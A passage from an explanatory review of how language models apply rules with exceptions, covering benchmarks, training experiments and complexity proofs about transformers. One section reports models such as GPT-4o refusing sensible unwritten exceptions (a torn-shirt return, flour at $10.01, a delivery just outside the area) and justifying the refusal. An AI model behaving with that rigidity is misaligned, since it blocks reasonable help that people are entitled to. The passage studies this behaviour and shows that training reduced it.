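In the chain conversations, the models also had to say whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, and Llama-3.1-70B 85.1%. Yet both rarely answered correctly about the conclusion itself. Sadhu and colleagues infer that such models recognise what the evidence means but fail to revise their answer.

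A follow-up test weakens that reading. The researchers reversed the two questions for six models, which then had to judge the evidence before answering about the conclusion. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's, with thinking off, fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Much of the models' apparent insight into the evidence therefore depended on answering the question about the conclusion first. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which had the largest mismatches, were not among the six. The gap between supporting and defeating evidence stayed about the same or grew in all six models, so the order of the questions does not explain it.

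The answer key may explain part of the gap on chains. Suppose a Zibber is heavy, so it is probably downstairs and therefore probably dusty, and the model then learns that it is not downstairs. The program treats the chain as defeated and marks "no" as the correct answer when the model is asked if the Zibber is dusty. But the new fact only removes the reason to think it is dusty, without showing that it isn't, so a cautious reasoner would answer "unknown".

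GPT-5-mini's results fit this explanation. In the hierarchies, where an exception denies the property itself, it handled 99.7% of the defeating evidence correctly. In the chains, its final answer matched its opening one in only 2% of the cases where the correct answer had changed, so it does not seem to have simply kept answering "yes". GPT-5.1 wrongly kept its opening answer in 43% of such cases, which looks much more like a real failure to revise.

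Qwen3-32B is the most informative model on the question of architecture. With thinking off, it was 67 points less accurate on chains after defeating evidence than after supporting evidence. Turning thinking on reduced that gap to less than one point. The weights were the same, so most of the errors with thinking off were failures to use an ability the model already had. Thinking also reduced the gap on hierarchies, from 29.5 points to 6.5.

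A model should keep its answer when a new fact is irrelevant. In the easier branching hierarchies, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1%. On branching hierarchies, all seven models tested improved when the researchers replaced the invented names with real ones, such as "mandolin", and left the rules unchanged. Gemma-4-12B rose from 65.9% to 90.1%. The models may have remembered useful facts, or familiar names may have made the branches easier to keep apart. Either way, the improvement came from what the models had learned in training, since the architecture and the structure of the problems had not changed. Real names made little consistent difference on chains.

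### Larger systems of rules

ArgGYM, the benchmark by Deveci and colleagues, tests models on whole systems of interacting rules, most of them written in symbols. Six of its twelve tasks require analysis. A model may have to translate a description into formal rules, list the steps that support a claim, explain why a claim fails, predict the effects of an update, or label claims as justified, overruled or undecided, either by the grounded procedure or by other standards. In the other six, the model must construct something, such as a new rule or priority that defeats one claim or rescues another. In the park example, an analysis task could be to decide whether the ambulance may enter, and a construction task could be to find what to add so that it may.

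A program computes the correct analyses and tests each construction by running it. As a check, the researchers also evaluated 11,400 systems of rules with a separately written program, and the two programs' results matched on the status of every claim. The benchmark has 1,440 problems, two for each combination of the twelve tasks, fifteen levels of structure and four ways of comparing the strength of arguments. A model succeeds on a problem only if its whole answer is right.

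The researchers tested 18 models, many of them with several amounts of reasoning. These are some of the results, using each model's best setting.

| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
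| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.4% | 40.6% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so 82.4% is a lower bound on what the best systems of late 2026 could score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.5% at its lowest reasoning setting, so about 21 points of its best score came from reasoning for longer. At its best, it translated 99.2% of the descriptions into working formal rules, but gave a complete explanation of why a claim failed in only 57.5% of cases.

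Models often got most of an answer right but not all of it. When Qwen3.5-27B had to label a list of claims, it got every label right in 72.5% of problems at levels 1–5 but only 10.0% at levels 11–15. Its score with partial credit fell much less, from 95.1 to 84.5 out of 100. Requiring every label to be right penalizes long answers, since each extra label is another chance for an error. However, in 45 of the 47 groups of results where a model solved at least one problem, it got more perfect answers than it would have if its errors were independent, so its mistakes were concentrated in particular problems.

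The researchers analysed 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claims that needed longer derivations were harder for 19 of them, and undecided claims were harder for 16. Asking about more claims did not reduce accuracy for any. Only six of the 11,671 failed analysis answers had the right content in the wrong layout, while 82.6% contained a wrong judgment.

Long derivations could be hard because the model can perform only a limited number of successive steps, or because a small chance of error at each step builds up even when the model has enough steps available. Most of these models also wrote a chain of thought, so the number of layers did not limit them as it limits a single pass. The decline with longer derivations is therefore weak evidence for a structural limit.

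Results also varied with the method used to rank arguments. Suppose a reliable gauge shows that the park is flooded, while a passer-by who may be unreliable says a warden is escorting the ambulance. The last-link principle compares only the final rules, so R4 beats R3. The weakest-link principle also considers earlier steps and premises, so the doubtful report can keep R4 from winning. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.9% on last-link problems and 71.8% on weakest-link problems, but the comparison is rough because the two sets contain different problems. When explaining why claims fail, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.3% under weakest-link and 28.3% under last-link.

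Models sometimes did worse when they had more options. In one task, they had to build a counterargument, and a second version also let them add strict rules, which have no exceptions. This made shorter solutions possible, but Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which rejects any answer more than twice as long as the shortest known solution. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with more reasoning, solving 50.8% of the strict-rule problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 11.7% at its highest. Because it could solve many of these problems at the lowest setting, its failures at the highest are not evidence of a structural limit.

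### Training a small model on these problems

Deveci and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, using ArgGYM's checker to supply the rewards. They generated new problems from levels 1 to 12 and gave a full reward for each completely correct answer, with partial credit on four of the analysis tasks. They then tested the model on 1,440 problems kept out of training.

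| Held-out problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Construction | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Analysis | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Combinations of task and level not used in training, levels 1–12 | 15.5% | 45.2% |
| Levels 13–15 | 6.2% | 38.4% |

This was one training run on one model with one reward design, so another run might turn out differently. The researchers also chose some of the training problems because the model already had some success on that kind, which makes the results on new combinations harder to interpret.

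Even so, the improvement on construction is strong evidence against a structural limit on those tasks, because training changed only the weights and would have left such a limit in place. The trained model scored 52.7% on the original benchmark, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 45.0%. It also improved on levels more complex than any it had trained on, so it had not just memorised solutions.

The small improvement on analysis is harder to explain. Construction may be easier to learn because it requires only one working addition, which a model could find without knowing the status of every other claim, while analysis requires every part of the answer to be correct. The model's limited size or the choice of rewards could also be responsible. Other language models can score well above 26.6% on analysis: Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 81.5% across the six analysis tasks on the original benchmark.

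The new skill only partly carried over to other tests. The model gained 1.1 and 1.4 points on two tests that state rules and exceptions explicitly, where it already scored above 92%. It gained 2.0 points on a test of whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an inference, partly because it gave readable answers more often. Its scores showed no real change on a test of inherited properties or on Belief-R, which checks whether models revise earlier conclusions. On Belief-R, the model almost never revised a conclusion when new evidence called for it, either before or after training.

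On another test, LogicBench, the model's score fell by 6.7 points on one type of question about exceptions and by 6.3 points on questions about priorities. If it had learned a general method for handling exceptions, it should have improved on these questions. It seems to have learned something more closely tied to the form of its training problems, which suggests that varied training data is important.

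The model solved no problems of one type in tests before or after training. To solve them, it must produce a required set of verdicts under the weakest-link principle by adding only priorities, and every solution needs a priority between two premises. Only one of 2,480 training attempts at this type earned a reward, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reinforce.

The problem type is hard for other models too. None solved more than 26.7% of these problems at any setting, and in 31 of the 42 settings they solved at most two out of 60. But a few models did solve some, so the problems are not impossible for language models. Qwen3.5-4B's failure shows a limit on what this training method could teach, but not whether the same model could succeed with different weights. Training on worked solutions might get around the lack of rewards, but the researchers did not try it.

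## Applying long written rules to particular cases

The four park rules would fit on a sign, and each exception states which rule it overrides. Statutes are much longer, and most of their provisions are irrelevant to any one case. Applying a statute requires finding the relevant provisions, following their cross-references, looking up terms defined in other sections, and checking for exceptions that may be many pages away. Tax law also requires a calculation. Researchers call this process statutory reasoning, and a mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong.

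### One tax bill, worked out in two ways

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose husband died in February 2016. She still lives with their son, born in 2000, in a house she maintains. In 2017 she had a gross income of $236,422 and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. She takes the standard deduction. The task is to work out how much tax she owes for 2017.

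In prose, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Tax rates depend on filing status. Alice is no longer married, but a "surviving spouse" pays the rates for married couples. She qualifies if her husband died in one of the two previous years, she has not remarried, and she maintains a home for a dependent.
2. Another section defines "dependent". Her son's status turns on his relationship to her, his age, where he lived, who supported him and whether he filed a joint tax return. He qualifies.
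3. The published answer implies that her deduction and exemptions come to $10,000, which leaves a taxable income of $226,422.
4. In that bracket, the tax is $35,928.50 plus 36% of everything above $140,000, or $67,040.42.
5. Alice is also an employer. She owes 6% of the $30,072 she paid in wages, or $1,804.32.

The total is $68,844.74. The question does not mention a tax on employers, so a model that overlooks the tax will answer $67,040 and get no credit.

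The second method is to translate the problem into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. This is a simplified version of the first step:

```
:- dynamic remarried/2.
spouse(alice, harold).
died(harold, 2016).
keeps_home(alice, 2017).
dependent(son, alice, 2017).

surviving_spouse(X, Year) :-
    spouse(X, Y), died(Y, D),
    D < Year, D >= Year - 2,
    keeps_home(X, Year),
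    dependent(_, X, Year),
    \+ remarried(X, Year).
```

The first line tells Prolog that facts about remarriage may exist, although there are none here. The symbol `:-` means "if", commas mean "and", and `\+` means "the program cannot prove that". Alice therefore counts as a surviving spouse until someone adds the fact that she remarried, which makes the rule defeasible.

Once the program exists, Prolog does the inference and the arithmetic, however long the chain of rules. The model still has to choose the right rules and record the facts correctly. If it enters the wrong filing status, the calculated tax will be wrong even though Prolog makes no mistake.

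### The benchmark and its scores

DeonticBench contains 6,232 tasks of this general kind, with a smaller hard subset in each domain. The last column gives the best score any model achieved on the hard subset.

| Domain | Task | All | Hard | Best hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax | Calculate the tax | 100 | 35 | 45.8% |
| Federal tax | Judge whether a claim follows | 276 | 30 | 70.0 F1 |
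| Airline baggage | Calculate the total cost | 300 | 80 | 95.5% |
| State housing law | Answer yes or no | 5,314 | 78 | 46.8 F1 |
| Immigration appeals | Predict the decision | 242 | 28 | 71.5 F1 |

F1 here means macro-F1, the average of how reliably a model identifies each of the two possible answers. GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, scored highest on tax calculation. Among general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3 did best with 44.4%. All these models date from 2025.

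The models answered directly, wrote a Prolog program, or wrote one after seeing solved examples. With solved examples, o3's score on baggage costs rose from 18.5% to 90.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 5.7% to 85.8%. Part of the gain may come from examples that show how to interpret the question. In one case, a passenger may check two of four bags free, and the answer key assumes the passenger chooses the two that minimize the total fee. But solved examples also lowered o3's score on tax calculation from 44.4% to 15.2%.

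Dou and colleagues also classified the errors on hard cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed in every attempt. In the tax calculations, between 42% and 52% of the failures came from recording the facts wrongly, and about a third came from applying the wrong rule. Numerical errors, including misapplied thresholds, made up 13% to 22%. In housing law, more than 90% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule.

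### What makes the hard cases hard

To find hard cases, the researchers had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every problem. A problem became a candidate if at least one of the six attempts failed. Human reviewers removed noisy or ambiguous candidates, and the researchers kept some of the rest as the hard subset. They then scored the same three models and others on that subset.

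This procedure lowers scores. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, about 74% of problems would produce at least one failure in six attempts. A low score on the hard subset is therefore weak evidence of how often a model fails on ordinary cases.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 answered 73% of the calculations in the full tax set correctly without writing a program, but scored 20.7% on the hard subset. The two figures are consistent, since a model that solved a fifth of the hard cases and all the others would score about 72% overall.

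The full set's questions, however, have been public since 2020, so models may have memorized them. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick out the original wording of test questions from among paraphrases. Their lowest estimates of contamination, corrected for guessing, ranged from 24.5% for GPT-4o to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the researchers changed numbers in both the rules and the cases, GPT-5.1's accuracy on tax calculations fell from 82% to 66%. Memorization cannot be the only reason for such drops, because Gemini 3 Pro showed much stronger signs of contamination than GPT-5.1 but fell only from 81% to 73%.

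When answering the hard housing questions directly, GPT-5.2 scored 17.4, GPT-5.1 18.4 and o3 20.8. Random guessing would score close to 50 unless one answer was much more common than the other. These models therefore usually gave the opposite of the official answer, unless many of their answers were unreadable, which also counts as wrong. Statute length is unlikely to explain these scores, because the statutes in the hard questions average 588 tokens, compared with 2,219 in the full set.

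Some official answers may be debatable. One housing question is whether Michigan eviction cases are first heard in municipal court. The statutes supplied give district courts jurisdiction and make municipal courts the proper venue where no district court operates. The official answer is "yes", but a careful lawyer might well say "usually not".

The way the researchers built the benchmark also counts against a structural explanation. They used o3 to write a reference program for each task and discarded any task where o3 failed twice. Every remaining case therefore has a program that runs and gives the official answer. A faulty program can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck, but it is very unlikely to calculate a tax bill correctly to within a dollar. A language model that can write and run programs can therefore solve the hard tax cases, though perhaps unreliably.

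### Training on the reference programs

Dou and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. They first trained it to reproduce reference programs, then to prefer those programs to the original model's attempts. A final stage of reinforcement learning gave full reward to programs that produced the right answer and a small reward to broken programs that used the right building blocks.

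Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the trained model's score from 15.9% to 60.4% on hard baggage cases and from 10.3% to 46.4% on hard immigration appeals. But no combination of training and prompting raised its score above 9.9% on hard tax calculations. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning methods are not enough for robust reasoning about rules.

The tax result may have simpler causes in the training setup. Outside the hard subset, the benchmark has only 65 tax calculations, compared with more than 5,000 housing questions. The reinforcement learning stage also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Reference programs average 945 tokens for tax calculation and 1,236 for the hard cases, so the limit may have cut off many correct solutions before they could earn a reward. A larger and longer training run could also fail, but this run is weak evidence that the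 architecture was the obstacle.

### Letting the model search the statute

In *DAR*, a follow-up from June 2026, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues stored the statute as a file instead of putting all of it in the prompt. They ran the models in a harness, software that lets a model search files, run code and check its work over many turns. These are the results on the 35 hard tax calculations with a harness called Terminus-KIRA.

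| Model | Statute in the prompt | Searchable file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 11% |

Dou and colleagues report that frontier models gained and weaker open-weight ones lost, but the largest Qwen model also made a large gain and finished first. The smallest Qwen model scored 37% in a different harness, Claude Code, slightly above its score without a harness. Slow responses also explain some of the losses. Models had ten minutes per task, and across all domains about a quarter of the open-weight models' attempts with Terminus-KIRA ran out of time, compared with under 2% for the proprietary models.

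The scores are also less stable than they appear in the table. A single case changes a score by almost three percentage points. GPT-5.1 scored 54% here with the statute in its prompt, but 16% when answering directly in the April study of the same subset. That difference is larger than its gain from the harness. It scored 11% in another setup, where it passed parts of the work to copies of itself.

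Still, GPT-5.2 had the same weights in both columns. If the gain is real, many of the errors it made with the statute in the prompt were failures to use the statute.

The gain does not rule out a structural limit at the original number of computing steps, because the harness allows more. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning setting at "none", so it had little room for intermediate work without the harness. The harness also let it run calculations in Python. The improvement might come from the extra steps, Python or the search tool, and separating their effects would require giving the model one at a time. The 40% of cases that GPT-5.2 still got wrong do not establish a limit either, because it might solve them with another harness.

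### Newer models

Results from autumn 2026 distinguish understanding the rules from carrying them out. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on complete US tax returns written by accountants. The researchers counted a return as correct only if every line they checked was right. The models either worked out each return themselves or used the official forms and instructions to write a program that processed all the returns.

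| Model | Direct answer | With web search | Program, first draft | Program after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The comparison is slightly rough because, judging by the percentages, the first two columns cover 50 returns and the others 40. When debugging, the models could also check their programs against a separate set of solved returns. GPT-6 wrote its first draft without that help, and the draft still processed 95% of the returns correctly. GPT-6 had evidently understood nearly all the rules that these returns required, so its 38% on direct answers mostly reflects trouble applying them consistently. Even when answering directly, it got 83% of individual lines right, but some lines depend on a chain of up to 30 calculations, and a single error makes the whole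 return wrong.

Debugging did not always help. On forms for the previous tax year, GPT-6's first draft was perfect, and debugging reduced its score to 86.3%.

A perfect score on test returns also does not prove that a program is right in every case. The returns exercised only about 73% of the programs' branches, the alternative paths for different circumstances. Han and colleagues used formal proofs to compare 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's line calculations with reference versions. They proved 43 equivalent and found inputs for which the other seven gave different results from the reference. Opus 5.5's calculation was wrong in six of these. In the seventh, the reference was wrong because it used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers in Alice's position, where the instructions specify $200,000.

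Tax forms are easier to start with than statutes because officials have already turned the cross-references and exceptions into numbered steps. For statutes, translation into code helps most when people write the rules. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had models translate only the facts of each case, then combined them with human-written Prolog rules. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an old model, on tax calculations from 10% to 82%, because it could read the cases but not apply the statute by itself. For claims that involved no calculation, GPT-5.1 was more accurate when it answered directly (92%) than when it used this method (80%).

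### Translating law into defeasible deontic logic

Prolog has no built-in notion of obligation. Defeasible deontic logic does, and it also lets one rule override another. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, asked models to translate the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code into it. Two of the rules can be written as:

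- complaint ⇒ [O] ¬close
- complaint, consent ⇒ [P] close

The first obliges a phone company not to close a complaint, and the second permits closing it if the customer consents.

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly every time in the final comparison. Whole rules were harder, and even the best systems fully reproduced only 69% of the 52 rules in an expert's version.

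Cross-references caused errors. The code also lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models correctly made "complied with clause (c)" a condition, but their translation of clause (c) contained no rule that could establish compliance, so the permission could never apply. The models also gave the same idea different names in different passages. In the main experiment, each request contained only one short passage, so the model had no access to its earlier choices. Supplying all the passages together improved consistency slightly but made the translations less detailed.

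Horner and colleagues left out the priorities between rules because few passages needed them, so their results do not cover the part of the logic that decides the park example. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes overriding rules. Its system translates a text into a defeasible logic program, runs it, and gives the program and its results back to the model. This improved performance over the strongest alternative by up to 13.2% on conditional claims but only 5.5% on claims with exceptions.

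An expert's translation is an imperfect standard for judging a model's. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. Some of a model's apparent errors may be defensible readings, especially where the law uses open-ended terms.

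### Exceptions nobody wrote down

The park rules don't mention fire engines, but a sensible warden would let one in to put out a fire. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether models make such unwritten exceptions. In one of their ten scenarios, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people asked, 72.7% would accept the return. In another, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10. The flour costs $10.01, and 92.3% would buy it.

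The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Opus 4, usually refused in both cases. People also became more lenient as the violation got smaller. Most people would refuse a delivery 15 miles outside a company's area, but 59.6% would approve one 0.01 miles outside it. The models generally refused whatever the distance. Asking them to reason from an ethical theory changed little, and GPT-4o justified refusing the flour as respect for the friend's wishes.

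Refusing is not always a mistake. Someone shopping for a friend could phone and ask, but the test allowed only yes-or-no answers. "Original condition" could also mean the condition the shirt arrived in, so accepting the return might not break any rule.

The researchers then trained two models on people's answers. They measured the average gap, in percentage points, between each model's refusal rate and the human rate.

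| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

For GPT-4o, 50 explanations per scenario worked better than 303 answers without explanations. DiSorbo and colleagues infer that a model may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. Gemini did slightly better with answers alone, which does not support this inference. The averages also cover different sets of scenarios, so small differences between them mean little.

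Another weakness of the measure is that a model that always sided with the majority would still show a gap, because people disagree. If it approved every delivery 0.01 miles outside the area, its refusal rate would be about 40 points below the human rate. A small gap therefore means that a model reproduces the spread of opinion among the participants, who were members of the American public, but not that its individual decisions are better.

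Even so, a small amount of data changed the behaviour substantially, which is strong evidence that this rigidity is not a structural limit. The effect carried over to scenarios outside the training data, where the gap averaged 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. A separate check showed that the models had not merely learned to say yes more often, however serious the violation.

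## What a transformer can compute in a single pass

Most of the errors described so far shrank or disappeared when models got a better prompt, more steps, tools or further training. Showing that a limit is structural requires a proof that covers every setting of the weights, so the remaining failures are not enough. The best-known proofs concern a single pass, and many compare the transformer with a simpler device called a circuit.

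### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from the bits that feed into it. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses a single input. For an ambulance, the four park rules reduce to a small circuit. If e stands for an emergency call, f for a flood and w for a warden's escort, the ambulance may enter when this formula is true:

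e ∧ (¬f ∨ w)

A NOT gate reverses f, an OR gate combines the result with w, and an AND gate combines that with e. The longest path from an input to the output passes through three gates, so the circuit has depth 3. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many successive steps a calculation takes with enough hardware.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every input length n takes a family of circuits, one for each n. Complexity theorists classify problems by how these circuits grow with n.

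| Class | What solves the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, made of AND, OR and NOT gates | Does any of n rules forbid entry? |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added | Did most of n witnesses see a flood? |
| P | A program that runs in polynomial time | What follows from a list of n facts and rules? |

Fixed depth means the depth stays the same however long the input gets. Polynomial size means the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Gates may have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.

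AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0. Every problem in TC0 is also in P, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that whether the two classes are equal is still an open question. Most complexity theorists expect they are not. If they were equal, a fixed number of parallel steps would be enough to solve any problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

### Why a transformer is a shallow circuit

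Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, in a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each calculation grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

The proof builds a circuit that reproduces the transformer's calculation:

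1. The vector at each position takes up c log n bits, for some constant c, so it has at most nᶜ possible values. A circuit can compute any function of such a vector by brute force, with an AND gate to recognise each possible value and an OR gate for each bit of the result. Counting the NOT gates, this lookup table has depth 3. For an input of 1,024 tokens and vectors of 20 bits, it has about a million rows.
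2. One table turns each token and its position into a starting vector.
3. In each layer, a table computes the attention score for every pair of positions, all at the same time.
4. At each position, another circuit adds up the n scores. Adding n numbers takes majority gates, but the depth of this circuit, s, does not depend on n.
5. A table divides each score by the total and multiplies the corresponding vector by the result. A second adding circuit then sums these weighted vectors.
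6. A final table applies the position-wise network.

Each layer therefore uses three tables and two sums in succession, with a combined depth of 9 + 2s. For a transformer with d layers, the whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. Since n does not appear in this formula, a longer input needs more gates but no more depth.

The proof assumes little about attention. The score can be any function of the two vectors that fits within the precision limit, so the usual softmax formula is one case. The position-wise network is similarly unrestricted.

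The assumption of logarithmic precision looks stranger, because real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16. Taken literally, fixed precision would make them weaker still, since Kolaitis and Sengupta report that it limits a single pass to AC0. A position attending equally to n tokens must give each a weight of 1/n, which eventually becomes too small to represent. However, *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) calculates that one common 16-bit format can do this for about 10⁸ tokens, and another for about 10⁴². Logarithmic precision is therefore the more realistic model at the lengths people use. Much higher precision would not help either, because Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that the bound still holds when the number of bits grows as fast as any polynomial in n.

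Whether a transformer receives information about word order also greatly affects what it can compute. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) proved in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* that transformers with fixed precision and no information about word order can detect only how often each token occurs in the input, and only up to some limit. Such a model could not tell "R3 beats R2" from "R2 beats R3". Real language models receive information about order, so this limit does not apply to them.

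The theorem depends on the number of layers staying the same as the input grows. It also covers only one output token, because a model that takes its own earlier output as input runs its layers again for each new token.

The theorem sets an upper bound, so it does not show that a transformer can solve every problem in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision can do so if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal also designed a transformer that takes a written description of a shallow circuit as part of its input and evaluates the circuit correctly. A transformer can therefore follow written instructions in a single pass, as long as the instructions require only a few successive steps.

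### A ranked list of rules

The simplest way to handle exceptions is to put the rules in a single order of priority and follow the highest-ranked rule that applies. Suppose there are m rules, with higher numbers for higher priority, and let aᵢ be 1 if all the conditions of rule i are met. Rule i decides the case when this formula is true:

aᵢ ∧ ¬(aᵢ₊₁ ∨ aᵢ₊₂ ∨ … ∨ aₘ)

Rule i decides the case if it applies and no higher rule does. The act is permissible if the deciding rule permits it. One AND gate can check all the conditions of a rule, and one OR gate can check whether any higher rule applies, even if there are thousands. Once the facts are available as bits, a circuit of depth 6 is enough for a list of any length.

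This calculation needs no majority gates, so it is in AC0. Chiang notes that the same is true of finding the largest of n numbers, a similar problem. A transformer could do the calculation fairly directly. Early layers could mark the rules that apply, and a later layer could give those rules attention scores that rise steeply with rank, so that almost all the weight falls on the highest-ranked one.

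This method gives the correct verdict in all eight rows of the park table. The grounded procedure took several rounds to admit the escorted ambulance, but this method doesn't need them because the four rules are completely ranked. The TC0 bound therefore doesn't explain why a model would get this case wrong in a single pass. The same is true for a much longer list of rules, as long as the ranking is explicit and no rule depends on another's conclusion.

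### Rules that trigger other rules

Statutes rarely meet that second condition. In the tax example, Alice's rate depended on whether she was a surviving spouse, which depended on whether her son was a dependent.

A Horn rule has the form "if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₖ, then B", where none of the conditions contains a "not". Forward chaining, the standard way to find out what follows from such rules, starts with the known facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions have all been established, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each round except the last adds at least one conclusion, so the procedure finishes in polynomial time and the problem is in P. But each round may depend on the one before, and the number of rounds can grow with the number of rules.

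Deciding whether a conclusion follows from a set of Horn rules is P-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems in P to parallelize, and if it were in TC0, every other problem in P would be too. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on this standard result, as does the more recent *When do modal definability and preservation theorems transfer to the finite?* (2026).

The reason is that Horn rules can describe any circuit. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z, for example, becomes three rules:

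- If x is on and y is on, then z is on.
- If x is off, then z is off.
- If y is off, then z is off.

Similar rules describe OR and NOT gates. Checking whether "the output is on" follows from the rules then amounts to running the circuit, which may be very deep. Deep circuits of polynomial size can do any polynomial-time calculation, so a shallow method for all Horn rules would give a shallow method for every problem in P.

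Unless TC0 equals P, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly handle every set of Horn rules in a single pass. This is a structural limit in the strict sense, but it depends on TC0 and P being different, which nobody has proved.

Some simpler kinds of rule are also too hard, assuming other unproved separations between complexity classes. When every rule has just one condition, the problem is to decide whether a chain of rules leads from a known fact to the conclusion, much like finding a route through one-way streets. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, point out that transformers cannot solve all such problems in a single pass unless L equals NL. L is the class of problems a program can solve with memory proportional to log n, and NL is the corresponding class for a program that can also make lucky guesses.

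The same difficulty can arise with priorities. A rulebook might list them only as pairs, in no particular order, with each pair showing which rule overrides the other. A model would then have to follow a chain of pairs to compare two rules that are far apart in the ranking. Numbering the rules by rank would avoid the problem.

Nested conditions are another source of depth, as when an exception to a permission has its own exception. Chiang considers logical formulas in which every basic statement is already marked true (1) or false (0), such as (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1). A transformer can check in a single pass that the brackets match. But it cannot evaluate every such formula correctly in a single pass unless TC0 equals NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow in proportion to log n but whose gates have at most two inputs. NC1 lies between TC0 and P, so this result needs a stronger assumption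 than the one for Horn rules.

Logarithmic growth is slow, however. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) studies questions whose parts form a tree, with each part's answer depending on the answers below it. Under the same assumption about NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such questions. But a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for balanced binary trees, and such a tree has only about 20 levels even with a million parts.

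### Chains of exceptions

The grounded procedure, which determines what arguments to accept given the attacks between them, is as hard as forward chaining. *On the Intertranslatability of Argumentation Semantics* (Dvořák and Woltran, 2014) proves that deciding whether a given argument is in the grounded extension is P-complete. The proof turns any set of Horn rules into a graph of attacks.

Take the fact x and the rule "if x, then z". The graph has an argument r₁ for the fact, an argument r₂ for the rule, and an argument for each of x and z, which can be read as "x has not been established" and "z has not been established". An extra argument, t, represents the final answer. Every rule attacks its own conclusion, every condition attacks the rules that need it, and z attacks t. (The arguments for x and z also attack themselves, and t attacks them both, so that neither can ever be accepted.)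 The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Nothing attacks r₁, so the procedure accepts it and rejects x.
2. The only attacker of r₂ was x, so the procedure accepts r₂ and rejects z.
3. The only attacker of t was z, so the procedure accepts t.

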